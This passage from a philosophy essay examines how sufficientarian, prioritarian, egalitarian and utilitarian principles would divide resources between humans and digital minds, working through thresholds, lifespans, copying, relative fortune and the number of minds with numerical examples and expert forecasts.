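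A head-count of those who have enough does not always favor digital minds. With a pool of 50 units, we could lift the digital mind to the threshold with 5 units, leaving up to 45 for the human, or lift the human with all 50, leaving the digital mind at zero. Both options get one being to the threshold, so a head-count ranks them equally, though few people would be indifferent between them. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) reports that both Casal, who criticizes sufficientarianism, and the philosopher Robert Huseby, who defends it, reject head-counts as a guide to redistribution.

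An alternative is to measure how far everyone falls short. Basili and colleagues analyze two ways of doing this for levels of capability. One adds up the shortfalls, and the other reduces the largest shortfall first. If we measure shortfalls in welfare instead and have 40 units of resources to divide, the sum is smallest when the digital mind gets 5 units and the human gets 35. Each of the first 5 units would reduce the digital mind's shortfall by 10 or the human's by 1, and after that only the human still has a shortfall. Reducing the largest shortfall first instead gives both a welfare level of about 36.

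Compared with minimizing the total, helping the worst off first gives the human about 1.4 more units of welfare and the digital mind 13.6 fewer, and it leaves nobody with enough. This seems a poor trade unless even small differences below the threshold are very important. Benbaji, in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, denies that in a world of two people who both lack enough, the worse off should get even some priority.

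Crisp's position lies between these. Below the threshold he wants benefits to matter more if they are larger, if they go to more people, and if the recipients are worse off. Bossert and colleagues turn part of this into a formula. They first compare only those below the threshold, and consider those above it only to break a tie. A simple member of their family ranks outcomes by the sum of

(50 − *w*)² + *B*

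over every being whose welfare *w* is below 50, where a smaller sum is better. Squaring makes it more urgent to help someone far below the threshold than someone just under it. *B* is a fixed penalty for each being who lacks enough, however narrowly.

If *B* is zero, the best division leaves the digital mind at 48.5, slightly short of enough, because the human has a stronger claim to the last fraction of a unit. If *B* is above about 2.2, it is better to lift the digital mind to 50 and leave the human at 35. As *B* grows, the ranking approaches a head-count. *Critical-level Sufficientarianism* (Kamaga, Cato and Bossert, 2021) examines the special case without a penalty.

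The human gets at least 35 of the 40 units, or 87.5% of the pool, under every aim except the head-count. She gets 50% when there are 100 units and the surplus goes wherever it produces the most welfare. Scarcity reduces the number of units she gets but raises her share, because the digital mind needs so little to have enough.

### What happens to the human's existing surplus?

In the existing-holdings case, both parties already have more than 50 units. A sufficientarian who thinks distribution above the threshold doesn't matter has no reason to transfer anything to the digital mind. But she also has no reason to object to a transfer, as long as the human keeps 50 units. Any protection for the rest of the human's holdings has to come from the human's entitlement to them or from some other principle.

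A sufficientarian who maximizes welfare above the threshold does have a reason to transfer resources from the human to the digital mind. She transfers 50 units, which leaves the human at 50 and the digital mind at 700. She stops there because one more unit would push the human below the threshold.

Whether a digital mind that already has enough can claim more depends on whether those below the threshold have absolute priority. Cato calls such priority "the very heart of sufficientarianism". If he is right, the digital mind has no claim to the next unit of resources while anyone is below the threshold, however much it would gain. Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, argues that absolute priority is excessive, partly because it ignores the size of the benefits to those above the threshold, and proposes balancing sufficiency against other considerations. Timmer reports Huseby's reply that absolute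 priority is attractive because it stops benefits to those at the top from outweighing benefits to the least well off.

Other sufficientarians prefer a limited priority. Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* proposes that people below a privileged level of well-being should get at least some priority over people above it. Suppose a unit of welfare below 50 counts *m* times as much as a unit above. Once the human is at 50, taking a unit from her reduces weighted welfare by *m*, and giving it to the digital mind adds 10. She keeps her 50 units if *m* is 11 but loses them all if *m* is 9. If the digital mind's conversion rate is 120, she keeps them only if *m* is above 120. Limited priority therefore avoids the extreme verdicts, but a digital mind with a high enough conversion rate still gets all her units.

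Crisp accepts absolute priority and some of its harsher results. With a threshold of 25, he would raise one person from 22 to 24 rather than raise a whole group from 26 to 100. But he gives no priority to trivial benefits, even below the threshold. Under this exception, if losing one unit is trivial for the human, the digital mind could take her units one at a time, gaining 10 from each, until she had none. Crisp's view protects her only if we judge the losses together, as a fall from 50 to zero.

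### Enough by whose standard?

The threshold of 50 was only an assumption, and sufficientarians disagree about where to set it. One option is to use the same welfare level, *T*, for everyone. The human then needs *T* units of the shared pool and the digital mind needs *T*/10, so both can have enough only if *T* is at most 90.9. At 90.9, giving both enough uses the whole pool and leaves them with equal welfare. At 95, they would need 104.5 units, more than the pool contains, and above 100 the human could not have enough even with the whole pool.

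In the existing-holdings case, raising the common threshold first helps the human and then hurts her. Suppose we minimize the total shortfall and maximize welfare above the threshold. At a threshold of 50, the human loses 50 units, and at 90 she loses 10. At 150 she loses nothing, because she lacks enough and the digital mind has more than enough. If the digital mind gets its welfare of 200 from 20 units, it should even give her 5 of them, leaving the digital mind at 150 and the human at 105. But at a threshold of 300, both lack enough, and 10 of her units would lift the digital mind to the threshold. At 1,200, lifting it to the threshold would take all 100 of her units.

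Crisp asks whether his impartial spectator would set the threshold for compassion much higher after learning that the universe contains trillions of beings far better off than anyone on Earth. He finds this hard to answer, but his intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough for any being. By that standard, the human might already have enough, and the digital mind could probably reach the threshold with a small part of its resources.

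A common threshold also leads to strange results when beings differ in how good their lives can be. Crisp imagines a thousand humans in considerable pain at welfare 6 and a contented dog at 3. If the threshold is 5, absolute priority for those below it requires giving the dog better biscuits instead of relieving the humans' pain. Crisp is willing to take this view seriously. A human among digital minds could be in the dog's position. With a threshold of 150, a human at 100 who was flourishing by human standards would have absolute priority over a digital mind at 160 whose life had gone badly by its own standards.

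We could instead use the philosopher Jeff McMahan's notion of fortune, which is how a being's well-being compares with an appropriate standard, such as the lives its psychological capacities make possible. A sufficientarian could then set a separate threshold for each kind of being. Suppose she sets each threshold at half the well-being that the being could reach with the whole shared pool, so the threshold is 50 for the human and 500 for the digital mind. Each then needs 50 units from the pool, which leaves nothing over.

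In the existing-holdings case, these separate thresholds count against the human. She has enough with a welfare of 100, but the digital mind does not have enough with 200. It needs 30 more units to reach 500, and she can give them up and still have a welfare of 70. Even a sufficientarian who does not care about distribution above the threshold would now support the transfer. A company could also strengthen its digital minds' claims by giving them greater capacities. Basili and colleagues avoid separate thresholds by assuming symmetry, which means that whether an assignment is sufficient does not depend on who has it. This makes the principle impartial, but it assumes that the same level can be enough for every kind of being, which is the point in dispute.

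Timmer quotes Frankfurt as saying that a person has enough money if he is content with having no more than he has, or if it is reasonable for him to be content. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, notes that this standard may differ from person to person. Engineers could choose the standard for digital minds. A mind built to be content with one unit would make few demands on shared resources, and one built never to be content would make endless demands if only its actual feelings counted. The reasonableness requirement limits such demands, but human experience may be a poor guide to what a newly designed mind could reasonably want.

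Davies, in *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, considers a different individual standard, which he calls tolerability, and responds to the objection that such approaches reward expensive tastes. Other proposals concern a person's situation more than her feelings. Zameska lists autonomy and the "conditions of freedom" among them, and Axelsen and Nielsen propose freedom from duress. By these standards, a digital mind at welfare 200 might not have enough, because its owner could delete it at any moment. But it would then need legal protection, and giving it the human's resources might not help.

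### Does the surplus raise no question of justice?

Casal's *Why sufficiency is not enough* (2007) makes the best-known objection to the negative thesis. In an example that Timmer quotes, a hospital already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort when it receives a large donation of luxuries, including delicious meals and the best in world cinema. The administrators arbitrarily give all the luxuries to a few patients. Casal thinks this would be unfair, even though every patient has enough.

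The 45 spare units in the shared pool are much like the donation. An official might give them all to the digital mind because she likes its voice, or all to the human because she dislikes computers. A sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis in full cannot call either decision unjust. This is a strong objection because it rests on the official treating two claimants differently for no good reason, and doesn't depend on anyone being badly off.

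Axelsen and Nielsen reply that inequality does not violate justice once people have enough to be free from duress. Their reply is more convincing if the threshold is demanding, since a patient with a secure and free life has less to complain about. But the luxuries still have to go to someone, and a patient who is free from duress can reasonably ask why she was left out. Timmer also cites Philipp Kanschik's argument that indifference above the threshold is compatible with progressive taxation. This shows that the negative thesis need not have plutocratic consequences, but it does not show that an arbitrary division would be fair.

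Shields's shift thesis avoids the objection by allowing other principles to apply above the threshold. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* considers why sufficientarians might also accept an upper limit. With a limit at welfare 300, for example, the digital mind would receive at most 30 units of the shared pool, and the human would get the other 70.

Casal concluded, as Farrelly (2007) reports in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, that principles of sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but not replace them. Timmer argues that her objection affects only one view about what happens above the threshold and leaves sufficientarianism as such intact. The two positions are closer than they look, since someone who guarantees both parties 50 units and divides the other 45 equally might be a sufficientarian by Timmer's definition and an egalitarian with a safety net by most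 other people's. For the shared pool, the label matters less than the principle used to divide the remainder, because the human's share can range from 50 to 90.9 units.

### Why should anything change at the threshold?

The human's claim to another small benefit takes absolute priority over the digital mind's claim to an enormous one when the human's welfare is 49.9, but may have no priority at all when it is 50.1. Casal finds it strange that someone could "suddenly plummet" in this way. Arneson similarly argues that small changes in morally relevant facts should not cause large changes in what we ought to do, and that a capacity such as meaningful agency comes in degrees, with no unique level that could serve as the threshold.

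Some sufficientarians answer that important welfare levels do exist, such as the point at which a person is free from deprivation or can live autonomously. This is fairly plausible for humans, because food, safety and freedom from severe pain tend to support one another. Engineers could separate these goods in a digital mind, making it free from pain but not autonomous, or autonomous but constantly at risk of deletion. There might then be no single welfare level that marks an important change in its life.

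Others make the drop less steep by using several thresholds, and Benbaji and Huseby have both defended views of this kind. A lower threshold at 20 would also improve the head-count in the 40-unit pool, since the human would be sure of at least 20 units. But the more thresholds a view has, the more it resembles prioritarianism. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has suggested that prioritarianism consists of many small shifts, and Huseby (2017) finds this plausible. If so, Shields's theory, which has a single shift, is a minimal form of prioritarianism. The objection that no threshold exists is then much weaker, but so is the claim that having enough is a distinct ideal.

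Timmer replies that a threshold can be part of the best conception of justice even if no fact about the world or human nature picks it out. He points out that Rawls gives basic liberties absolute priority over economic gains and faces similar objections about sudden changes in priority. The comparison is fair, but Rawls gives one *kind* of good priority over another, while a welfare threshold gives some units of welfare priority over others. Showing that Rawls has the same problem also does not solve it. *What is the Point of Sufficiency?* (2014) sets aside the difficulty of drawing the line and questions the value that is supposed to justify the threshold.

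If nature does not fix the threshold, people might choose it by a fair procedure. Basili and colleagues prove that certain voting rules, including simple majority with an odd number of voters, give voters no reason to misreport their preferred threshold. Their proof assumes that each voter has a favorite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it. A self-interested digital mind in the existing-holdings case would not have such preferences, because if we minimize total shortfall and maximize welfare above the threshold, the digital mind gets all 100 of the human's units at a threshold of zero, none at 150, and all of them again at 1,200.

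## When is a digital mind worse off than a human?

Before people can choose a welfare threshold, they need to know whether it applies to a moment, a year or a whole life. Prioritarians and egalitarians need to know the same thing about "worse off". The existing-holdings case assumes that the digital mind, at 200, is twice as well off as the human, at 100. A utilitarian can ignore these levels, but anyone who favors the worse off must first work out who that is, and it will not always be the human.

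### A day, a year or a whole life

Suppose a human gets one unit of welfare a year and lives for 80 years. A company runs a digital mind at 1,000 times human speed for one day and then deletes it. The mind experiences 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, and gets ten units of welfare per experienced year.

| Period | Human's welfare | Digital mind's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| One experienced year | 1 | 10 |
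| One calendar day | 0.003 | 27 |
| Whole life | 80 | 27 |

While it is running, the digital mind is 10,000 times as well off as the human by calendar time and ten times as well off by experienced time. Shulman and Bostrom think experienced time is the right measure. But the digital mind's whole life contains only about a third as much welfare as the human's. A prioritarian with γ = 1 who compares experienced years gives a small benefit to the human ten times the weight of the same benefit to the digital mind. If the prioritarian compares whole lives instead, the digital mind's benefit gets about three times the weight of the human's.

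Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to produce many short digital lives. Companies could keep erasing "obsolete" minds and running more profitable ones on the same hardware. The erased minds would be psychologically mature and able to live long, but most would die young unless someone subsidized them. If dying young is a large deprivation for a being that could have lived long, or is very unfair when others do live long, these minds could have an especially strong claim to a longer life or other compensation. Shulman and Bostrom add that if death is bad in itself, and not only because of the life it cuts off, rapid turnover also means more of this harm per year lived.

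For a mind this fast, the claim would be strong but easy to satisfy. Each day adds 27 units, so the mind overtakes the human's lifetime total within three days. From then on, priority based on whole lives favors the human.

This assumes that we can add up the welfare in each year to get the welfare in a life. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* gives a reason to doubt that. He thinks it would be irrational to give up a guaranteed fifty more good years for a 50% chance of a hundred and a 50% chance of instant death, which suggests that a hundred good years are worth less than twice as much as fifty. One explanation he offers is that much of a life's value comes from core projects that a person can complete within a normal lifespan, so further years add little. Someone might refuse the gamble out of caution alone, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, a digital mind that lives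 for a thousand years may be less far ahead of a human than its total welfare suggests, and one that lives for 2.7 years may be further behind, unless its designers gave it projects that fit into a day.

Whole-life comparisons also seem to give the wrong answer when someone is suffering. Suppose a digital mind has had a thousand blissful years but is now in agony because of a fault, while a human with a much lower lifetime total is slightly bored. Few people would think the human's lower total makes her boredom more urgent than the digital mind's agony. Comparing lifetime totals is more plausible when the good to be divided is additional life.

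Humans might also claim priority over digital minds that will outlive them by centuries. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, considers the elves of fantasy fiction, who resemble humans psychologically but live many times longer. Egalitarians and prioritarians who compare whole lives should strongly favor humans over elves. Readers of these stories do not think humans should get this priority, and when a story depicts discrimination against elves, readers are generally meant to react as they would to racism.

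Crummett explains this by our tendency to discount inequalities that come from natural forces rather than from what people do. If elves lived longer only because society gave them resources denied to humans, the gap would seem objectionable. Crummett takes no position on whether the tendency is justified. Luck egalitarians reject it because nobody chooses their species. Social egalitarians such as Elizabeth Anderson accept it because they object to oppression and hierarchy, not to unequal natural gifts. Anderson recalls that Rawls was appalled by the film *Amadeus* and its sympathy for Salieri, who resented Mozart's greater talent despite having a good income and position.

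If the tendency is justified, a human has little claim against a digital mind just because it will outlive her. A digital mind that a company deletes after a day has a much better claim, because the company decided when its life would end. Faria (2024) describes a similar issue about cats in a review of the philosopher Tatjana Višak's book *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*. Višak holds that cats are worse off than equally happy humans because they die sooner, but she sees no point in worrying about this while we cannot prolong a cat's natural life expectancy. That reason would not apply to a digital mind, because we could prolong its life by leaving the computer on.

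### Are erased copies separate people?

So far the deleted mind has counted as a person whose life lasted one day. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge in a footnote that this may be unclear. An exact or almost exact copy of a mind might be a new person or another instance of the person whose mind was copied.

Suppose the company starts a copy of the same template every morning for a year and deletes it every night. The computers do the same things whether the copies are separate people or one person. If they are separate people, each of the 365 has a lifetime total of 27 and is worse off than the human. If they are one person, that person has lived for a thousand years and has a total of 10,000, which is 125 times the human's.

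It is hard to believe that the copies share a single thousand-year life if none of them remembers the day before. Even if they do, the person could never carry a project from one day to the next, so on Chappell's explanation most of those years might add little. But if the company saves the mind's memories every night and restores them in the morning, deletion looks more like sleep, and the mind has not died young.

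Whether a copy is worse off than the human can also depend on whether the life it remembers counts as its own. Suppose the template lived for 20 experienced years, at ten units a year, before being copied. If those years are part of the copy's life, its total is 227 and the human is worse off. If they belong only to the template, the copy's total is 27, even though it remembers a long and happy life.

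The objection is weakest in the case Shulman and Bostrom emphasize, where the newest edition replaces an older mind, because a successor that differs substantially from the deleted mind can't easily count as continuing its life. In the other cases, a prioritarian who compares whole lives needs a theory of personal identity as well as a value for γ. One who compares present welfare can leave the question of identity open, because a running copy has the same welfare now whoever it is.

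### Humans in the position of mice

Leaving aside length of life, suppose that a digital mind has a welfare of 500 out of a possible 1,000, while a human has 80 out of a possible 100. The human is worse off if we compare how much welfare each has, but the digital mind is worse off if we compare how far each falls short of what it could have.

McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, would separate the two comparisons. A dog may have a level of well-being that would be terrible for a normal human adult and still be flourishing. In his terms, its well-being is low but its fortune, measured against an appropriate standard, is good. He thinks that principles such as priority to the badly off are about fortune, which would explain why hardly anyone believes we owe dogs compensation for being dogs. (The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart may have been an exception. He is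 said to have let his cat keep his favorite armchair out of pity for its misfortune in not being a person.)

The distinction matters because humans are normally much better off than mice. If a unit of welfare matters equally whoever has it, egalitarians and prioritarians seem to have a strong reason to shift resources from humans to mice. Peter Vallentyne called this the problematic conclusion in "Of Mice and Men". Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* that we might have to put out expensive cheeses for mice and carrots for rabbits, which he finds absurd.

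Crummett replies that this does not follow in practice. As long as priority is not absolute, larger benefits to humans can outweigh smaller ones to mice. And if greater mental capacities also allow greater suffering, the worst-off humans may be worse off than any mouse. Kagan's argument is stronger if he means that it is absurd to object to the gap between humans and mice, whatever we could do about it.

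According to Faria's earlier blog post *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?*, Vallentyne's solution is to distribute fortune, meaning well-being relative to cognitive capacities. Kagan's solution is to give animals a lower moral status than humans and adjust the distributive principles accordingly. On a sufficientarian view, for example, a mouse would have enough at a much lower level of welfare than a human would.

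Both solutions protect humans against mice, but they work against humans if digital minds have greater capacities than we do. If we measure fortune as a fraction of capacity, the human is at 80% and the digital mind is at 50%. When the human gives up one unit of resources, she loses 1% of her capacity and the mind gains 10 welfare, which is also 1% of its capacity. The mind's tenfold efficiency therefore makes no difference, but the mind now counts as worse off than the human. The table compares how many units a prioritarian would transfer to the digital mind, assuming constant conversion rates until the mind reaches 1,000 welfare.

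| γ | Units transferred if welfare matters | Units transferred if fortune matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | anything from 0 to 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 15 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 |

If welfare matters, the human keeps everything once γ reaches about 1.3. If fortune matters, she loses 15 units at any positive γ, which leaves both parties at 65% of capacity. Her welfare falls from 80 to 65, while the digital mind's rises from 500 to 650. The two measures agree at γ = 1 because only percentage changes matter there, and those changes are the same whether we count welfare or fractions of capacity.

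Kagan's solution could have a similar effect. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book, he says that anyone who accepts a hierarchy of moral status must be open to "superior beings" with a higher status than ours. He finds this humbling but not unacceptable. He also conjectures that a workable morality would have no more than about half a dozen levels of status, because we could not reliably apply more. A digital mind slightly more capable than a human might then share her status, while one with ten times her capacities might have a higher status.

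A human who claims priority because her welfare is 80 and the digital mind's is 500 therefore has to consider the same claim from a mouse. If the mouse is at 2, a prioritarian with γ = 2 gives a small benefit to the mouse 1,600 times as much weight as the same benefit to her. She could accept this and hope that few benefits to mice are large enough to matter. Or she could say that capacities affect claims only up to the human level, and that all beings above it compare welfare as equals. That cutoff would be convenient for humans, and Kagan, who considers a hierarchy of this shape, finds it hard to see what would be special about the human range.

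### Is relative welfare the right measure?

The best argument for fortune is that a being does not seem deprived merely because it lacks goods that other kinds of being enjoy. McMahan points out that he is not unfortunate for being unable to walk on walls, although flies can and he would be better off if he could. Similarly, a human who can't experience a digital mind's most intense pleasures may have no grounds for complaint.

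But the standard can change. McMahan says he might feel unfortunate if enough other humans learned to walk on walls. Similarly, if many humans acquired the pleasures of digital minds through enhancement, the rest might reasonably feel deprived without having lost any welfare. McMahan also describes the public pity for Michael Jackson during his legal troubles, which seemed to assume that a star with anything less than perfect bliss must be deprived. A digital mind with a welfare of 500 out of a possible 1,000 may deserve that sort of pity. It has missed a great deal, but it is odd to conclude that its needs are more urgent than those of someone with a welfare of 80.

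It is also unclear which standard to use for a digital mind. McMahan discusses a Species Norm Account, on which a being is unfortunate if its well-being is far below what its species' characteristic capacities make possible. Digital minds have no biological species, and Shulman and Bostrom expect some of them to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. A digital mind could be unfortunate compared with others in its product line but fortunate compared with digital minds in general. In *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, Grau reports that McMahan criticizes the species norm and has his own Intrinsic Potential Account, which Grau thinks should leave room for species.

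If we measure a being's fortune against its own capacity, engineers can raise its fortune without improving its life. Suppose they lower the digital mind's maximum from 1,000 to 500 without changing its present experiences. It goes from 50% of its capacity to 100% and loses its claim to help. This resembles levelling down, except that the supposed improvement comes from removing a possibility instead of a benefit.

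Faria objects that relative measures treat some humans unacceptably. If well-being is measured relative to cognitive capacity, the interests of people with severe cognitive disabilities could count for less than the similar interests of the most gifted. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that some critics find comparisons between animals and people with cognitive disabilities unnecessary and offensive.) The Species Norm Account avoids part of the problem because it compares every human with the same standard, but it is the hardest account to apply to digital minds.

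Faria adds that the objection is especially clear for lives below zero. Suppose that a human is at −80 and could fall no lower than −100, while a digital mind is at −500 and could fall to −1,000. The human is closer to her worst possible life, but the digital mind is suffering more than six times as much. Giving her priority for that reason seems wrong, and it would seem no better to give the digital mind priority if their positions were reversed.

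Višak argues that members of different species have the same capacity for welfare despite their different cognitive capacities, so a happy mouse can in principle be as well off as a happy human. If this extended to digital minds, a human and a digital mind could not have capacities of 100 and 1,000. A digital mind at half its capacity would have less welfare than a human at four fifths of hers, so it would be worse off under both definitions.

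One of her arguments, as Faria reports it, is that pleasure evolved to help animals choose beneficial actions and does so in every species. This argument is a poor guide to minds that engineers design, whose pleasures need not have the same function or limits. It is also controversial for animals. Dung argues in *Dimensions of animal wellbeing* that if differences in consciousness determine differences in well-being, some species may systematically have higher or lower well-being than others.

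Fortune may be a good account of when to feel sorry for a being, or when someone has wronged it by stunting its life. It is a much less convincing guide to dividing resources, since it can give a being with an excellent life priority over one with a modest life just because the first could have had an even better life.

### When the efficient recipient is suffering

Digital minds might also be worse off than humans simply because their lives are full of suffering. Chappell uses this possibility to reconsider Nozick's utility monster. He shares Parfit's doubt that we can imagine a life good enough for such a monster, even if the benefits are spread over centuries. But he also agrees with Parfit that there is no plausible upper limit on how bad suffering can be in total. He therefore imagines a being that is arbitrarily long-lived, cannot be killed, and suffers immensely at every moment.

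Chappell first considers resources that nobody owns. The amount that would relieve a human's mild suffering for a week would relieve the utility monster's torturous agony for a year. A utilitarian would give everything to the monster, and Chappell finds this verdict very plausible. It is hard to disagree, even though one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's here, as they do in Nozick's case.

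The existing-holdings case changes in much the same way if the digital mind starts at −200 instead of 200. The table shows how many of her 100 units the human should give up under each principle. The prioritarian uses the exponential function from the transfer test, with *a* = 0.023, because the other formula does not work below zero.

| Principle | Digital mind starts at 200 | Digital mind starts at −200 |
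|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 100 | 100 |
| Prioritarianism | 0 | 36 |
| Equal welfare | 0 | 27 |
| Enough for everyone, at 50 | 0 | 25 |

The utilitarian answer is the same in both columns, but the other three change completely. All four views now favor giving the first 25 units to the digital mind, which raises it from −200 to 50 and leaves the human at 75. They disagree only about how to distribute the rest.

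Chappell takes this as a sign that the original monster was never a special problem for utilitarians. He thinks we either failed to imagine it properly or were expressing an ordinary prioritarian intuition. The second explanation fits the table, where the columns differ only in the digital mind's starting level. But people who reject the monster's claims on prioritarian grounds could still be right, so this explanation does not show that utilitarianism is correct.

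Taking resources that people already hold is harder to defend. In Chappell's most extreme version, humanity is certain to die out in a few years, and we could end our lives early to relieve the monster's remaining pain. He thinks the utilitarian verdict is much less obviously correct here, but still defensible. People who reject it may be favoring themselves only because they happened to start with the resources. That is a fair challenge to a bare preference for the status quo, but someone who believes in entitlements will say there are better reasons to care how people came to hold their resources.

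Concern for the worse off can also go too far. Chappell mentions the philosopher Theron Pummer's "Priority Monster", a being so much worse off than everyone else that the slightest relief for it could justify great harm to others. The exponential function has this result. A prioritarian might choose *a* = 0.023 to protect a comfortable human from being sacrificed for a happy digital mind. She would then have to accept pushing that human from 100 down to about −835 to raise a miserable digital mind from −1,000 to −999.

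A separate worry is about fairness to the many. In a case Chappell credits to a referee, the monster is at −220 and nine others are at −200. Each of ten resources could relieve two points of suffering for the monster or one point for anyone else. Giving everyone one resource leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199, while giving the monster all ten leaves everyone at −200. Some people prefer equal shares. Chappell thinks it would be unfair to treat those with greater needs the same as those who are already better off, and giving the monster all ten also relieves more suffering.

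His monster can't die, so only resources can relieve it. A company could usually pause a real digital mind that was suffering, or perhaps alter whatever makes it suffer, with little burden on anyone. Stopping it permanently might wrong a mind that wanted to continue. But before taking the human's holdings, we would have to ask whether the mind needs them or whether the people running it could stop hurting it.

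### What do experts expect?

We can largely only guess how common suffering digital minds or extreme super-beneficiaries will be. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) collected forecasts in February and March 2025 from 67 people, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers and policy experts, professional forecasters, philosophers and cognitive scientists. They warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. They suggest also looking at a larger and more representative 2025 survey of AI researchers by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, which asked a narrower set of questions about subjective experience in AI.

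For the welfare questions, participants assumed the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and forecast the situation ten years later. They rated the expected net welfare of all digital minds from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, but 20% of those who answered expected net welfare to be negative. Optimists thought designers might deliberately make digital minds happy, or that happier minds might be more productive. Pessimists mentioned mistreatment, monotonous work, a lack of legal protection and painful training.

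Participants also estimated what share of total digital welfare would come from minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median was 7.5% and the most common answer was zero, but the mean was 23.1% because a minority expected a large share. Skeptics doubted that anyone could build such minds so soon or would profit from doing so, and some questioned whether the comparison with humans makes sense. Others pointed out that a few such minds could account for most of the total if they existed.

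Digital minds could be efficient at turning resources into welfare even if few of them are super-beneficiaries in Caviola and Saad's sense. Caviola and Saad define super-beneficiaries by their capacity for welfare, while Shulman and Bostrom define them by how much welfare they get from resources. A digital mind with an ordinary human capacity for welfare and a tiny electricity bill would meet only the second definition, and it could have the conversion rate of 10 in the standard cases.

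The forecasts of net welfare are even less informative for anyone who favors the worse off. If nine digital minds are at 100 and one is at −200, their net welfare is 700, but the one at −200 still has a stronger claim than any of the others. Comparing lifetime welfare adds another complication, because some participants thought that training might involve intense suffering even if digital minds were content once in use. That suffering could make each deployed copy worse off than a human over its whole life, but only if the copy is the same person as the system that went through training.

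## How does the number of digital minds change the verdicts?

Both standard cases contain a single digital mind, but copying software is much quicker than raising a child, so there could soon be billions of digital minds. They might then receive most of a pool of resources either because each has an unusually strong claim or because very many have ordinary claims.

### Strong claims and numerous claims

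In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate these two possibilities. They define a super-beneficiary by its efficiency, yet the first item on their list of nine ways to become one is reproductive capacity. Digital minds could soon vastly outnumber humans, they say, which would increase the collective strength of their claims. Mathers replies that a large population is evidence only that most welfare will be digital, not that any of its members is efficient or that the population as a whole would get more welfare from each unit of resources than humans would. Mathers allows that the mistake may just be a misplaced subsection.

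This seems right about the definition, but numbers can affect efficiency indirectly. If a human shares 100 units with one digital mind that can use only 5, a utilitarian gives the human 95. With ten such minds the human gets 50, and with twenty she gets nothing. No individual mind has become more efficient, but another mind can always gain 10 from the next unit. Easy copying can therefore give a group of digital minds steady returns, even though each member stops benefiting after 5 units.

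Numbers may also matter more than individual efficiency. Shulman and Bostrom note that if welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get larger, the greatest total would come from vast numbers of tiny minds. Similarly, some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that super-beneficiaries would matter much, because welfare capacity may not rise in proportion to computing power. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites another question from the survey, about how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. Many minds of modest capacity could reach those totals even if none were super-beneficiaries.

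### The shared pool with many digital minds

Suppose one human shares the pool of 100 units with *n* digital minds, each with a conversion rate of 10, and everyone starts at zero. If the human gets *h* units, each digital mind needs *h*/10 to be equally well off. So *h* + *nh*/10 = 100, and the human's share is

*h* = 100/(1 + *n*/10).

A prioritarian with γ = 1 gives every being the same number of units whatever its conversion rate, so the human gets 100/(1 + *n*). For other values of γ, the earlier formula gives the number of units each digital mind gets for every unit the human gets, and multiplying that by *n* gives the total for all the digital minds.

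| Principle | Human's units per unit for each digital mind | Human's units, *n* = 1 | *n* = 10 | *n* = 100 | *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal welfare | 10 | 90.9 | 50 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| Prioritarianism, γ = 2 | 3.2 | 76.0 | 24.0 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Prioritarianism, γ = 1 | 1 | 50 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Utilitarianism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second column doesn't depend on *n*. An egalitarian gives the human ten times as much as each digital mind, whether there is one digital mind or a thousand. But a hundred digital minds together get 90.9% of the pool. A principle can therefore favor the human over each digital mind and still give most resources to digital minds as a group.

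Under equal welfare, the human's share shrinks as digital minds become more numerous but grows as they become more efficient. If she shares with ten digital minds that are no more efficient than she is, she gets 9.1 units, compared with 50 if their conversion rate is 10. So on an egalitarian view, a human has more reason to worry about many ordinary digital minds than about the same number of super-beneficiaries.

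A group's small share of the total is not unfair in itself. If one disabled person lives among a hundred people without disabilities, she may receive far more than any of them and still only a small part of the total, and we wouldn't call the principle biased against her. Digital minds are unusual because somebody could quickly reduce her share from 90.9 units to 9.1 by pressing a button ninety-nine times to create more of them.

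The result is harsher for the human under versions of sufficientarianism that count how many beings have enough. With a threshold of 50, the human needs 50 units and each digital mind needs 5, so everyone can have enough if there are at most ten digital minds. With eleven, one being must fall below the threshold, and leaving out the human is as good as leaving out a digital mind. With twelve, leaving out the human brings twelve beings to the threshold, while including her brings only eleven. The twelve digital minds need 60 units, and this count doesn't depend on who gets the other 40, since they can't lift the human to 50. With twenty digital minds, bringing them all to the threshold uses all 100 units.

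With twelve digital minds, an egalitarian would put all thirteen beings at a welfare of 45.5. Nobody would have enough, but the human would still get more resources than anyone else. On the head-count view, she might get nothing because meeting her needs takes ten times as many resources as meeting a digital mind's, and this is worse for her than having a smaller equal claim.

All these figures assume that we can count digital minds, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear count when a system can copy itself and merge with the copies. An egalitarian would give the human 90.9 units if a thousand synchronized copies were a single person, but 1 unit if they were a thousand persons.

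### Do the newcomers bring anything with them?

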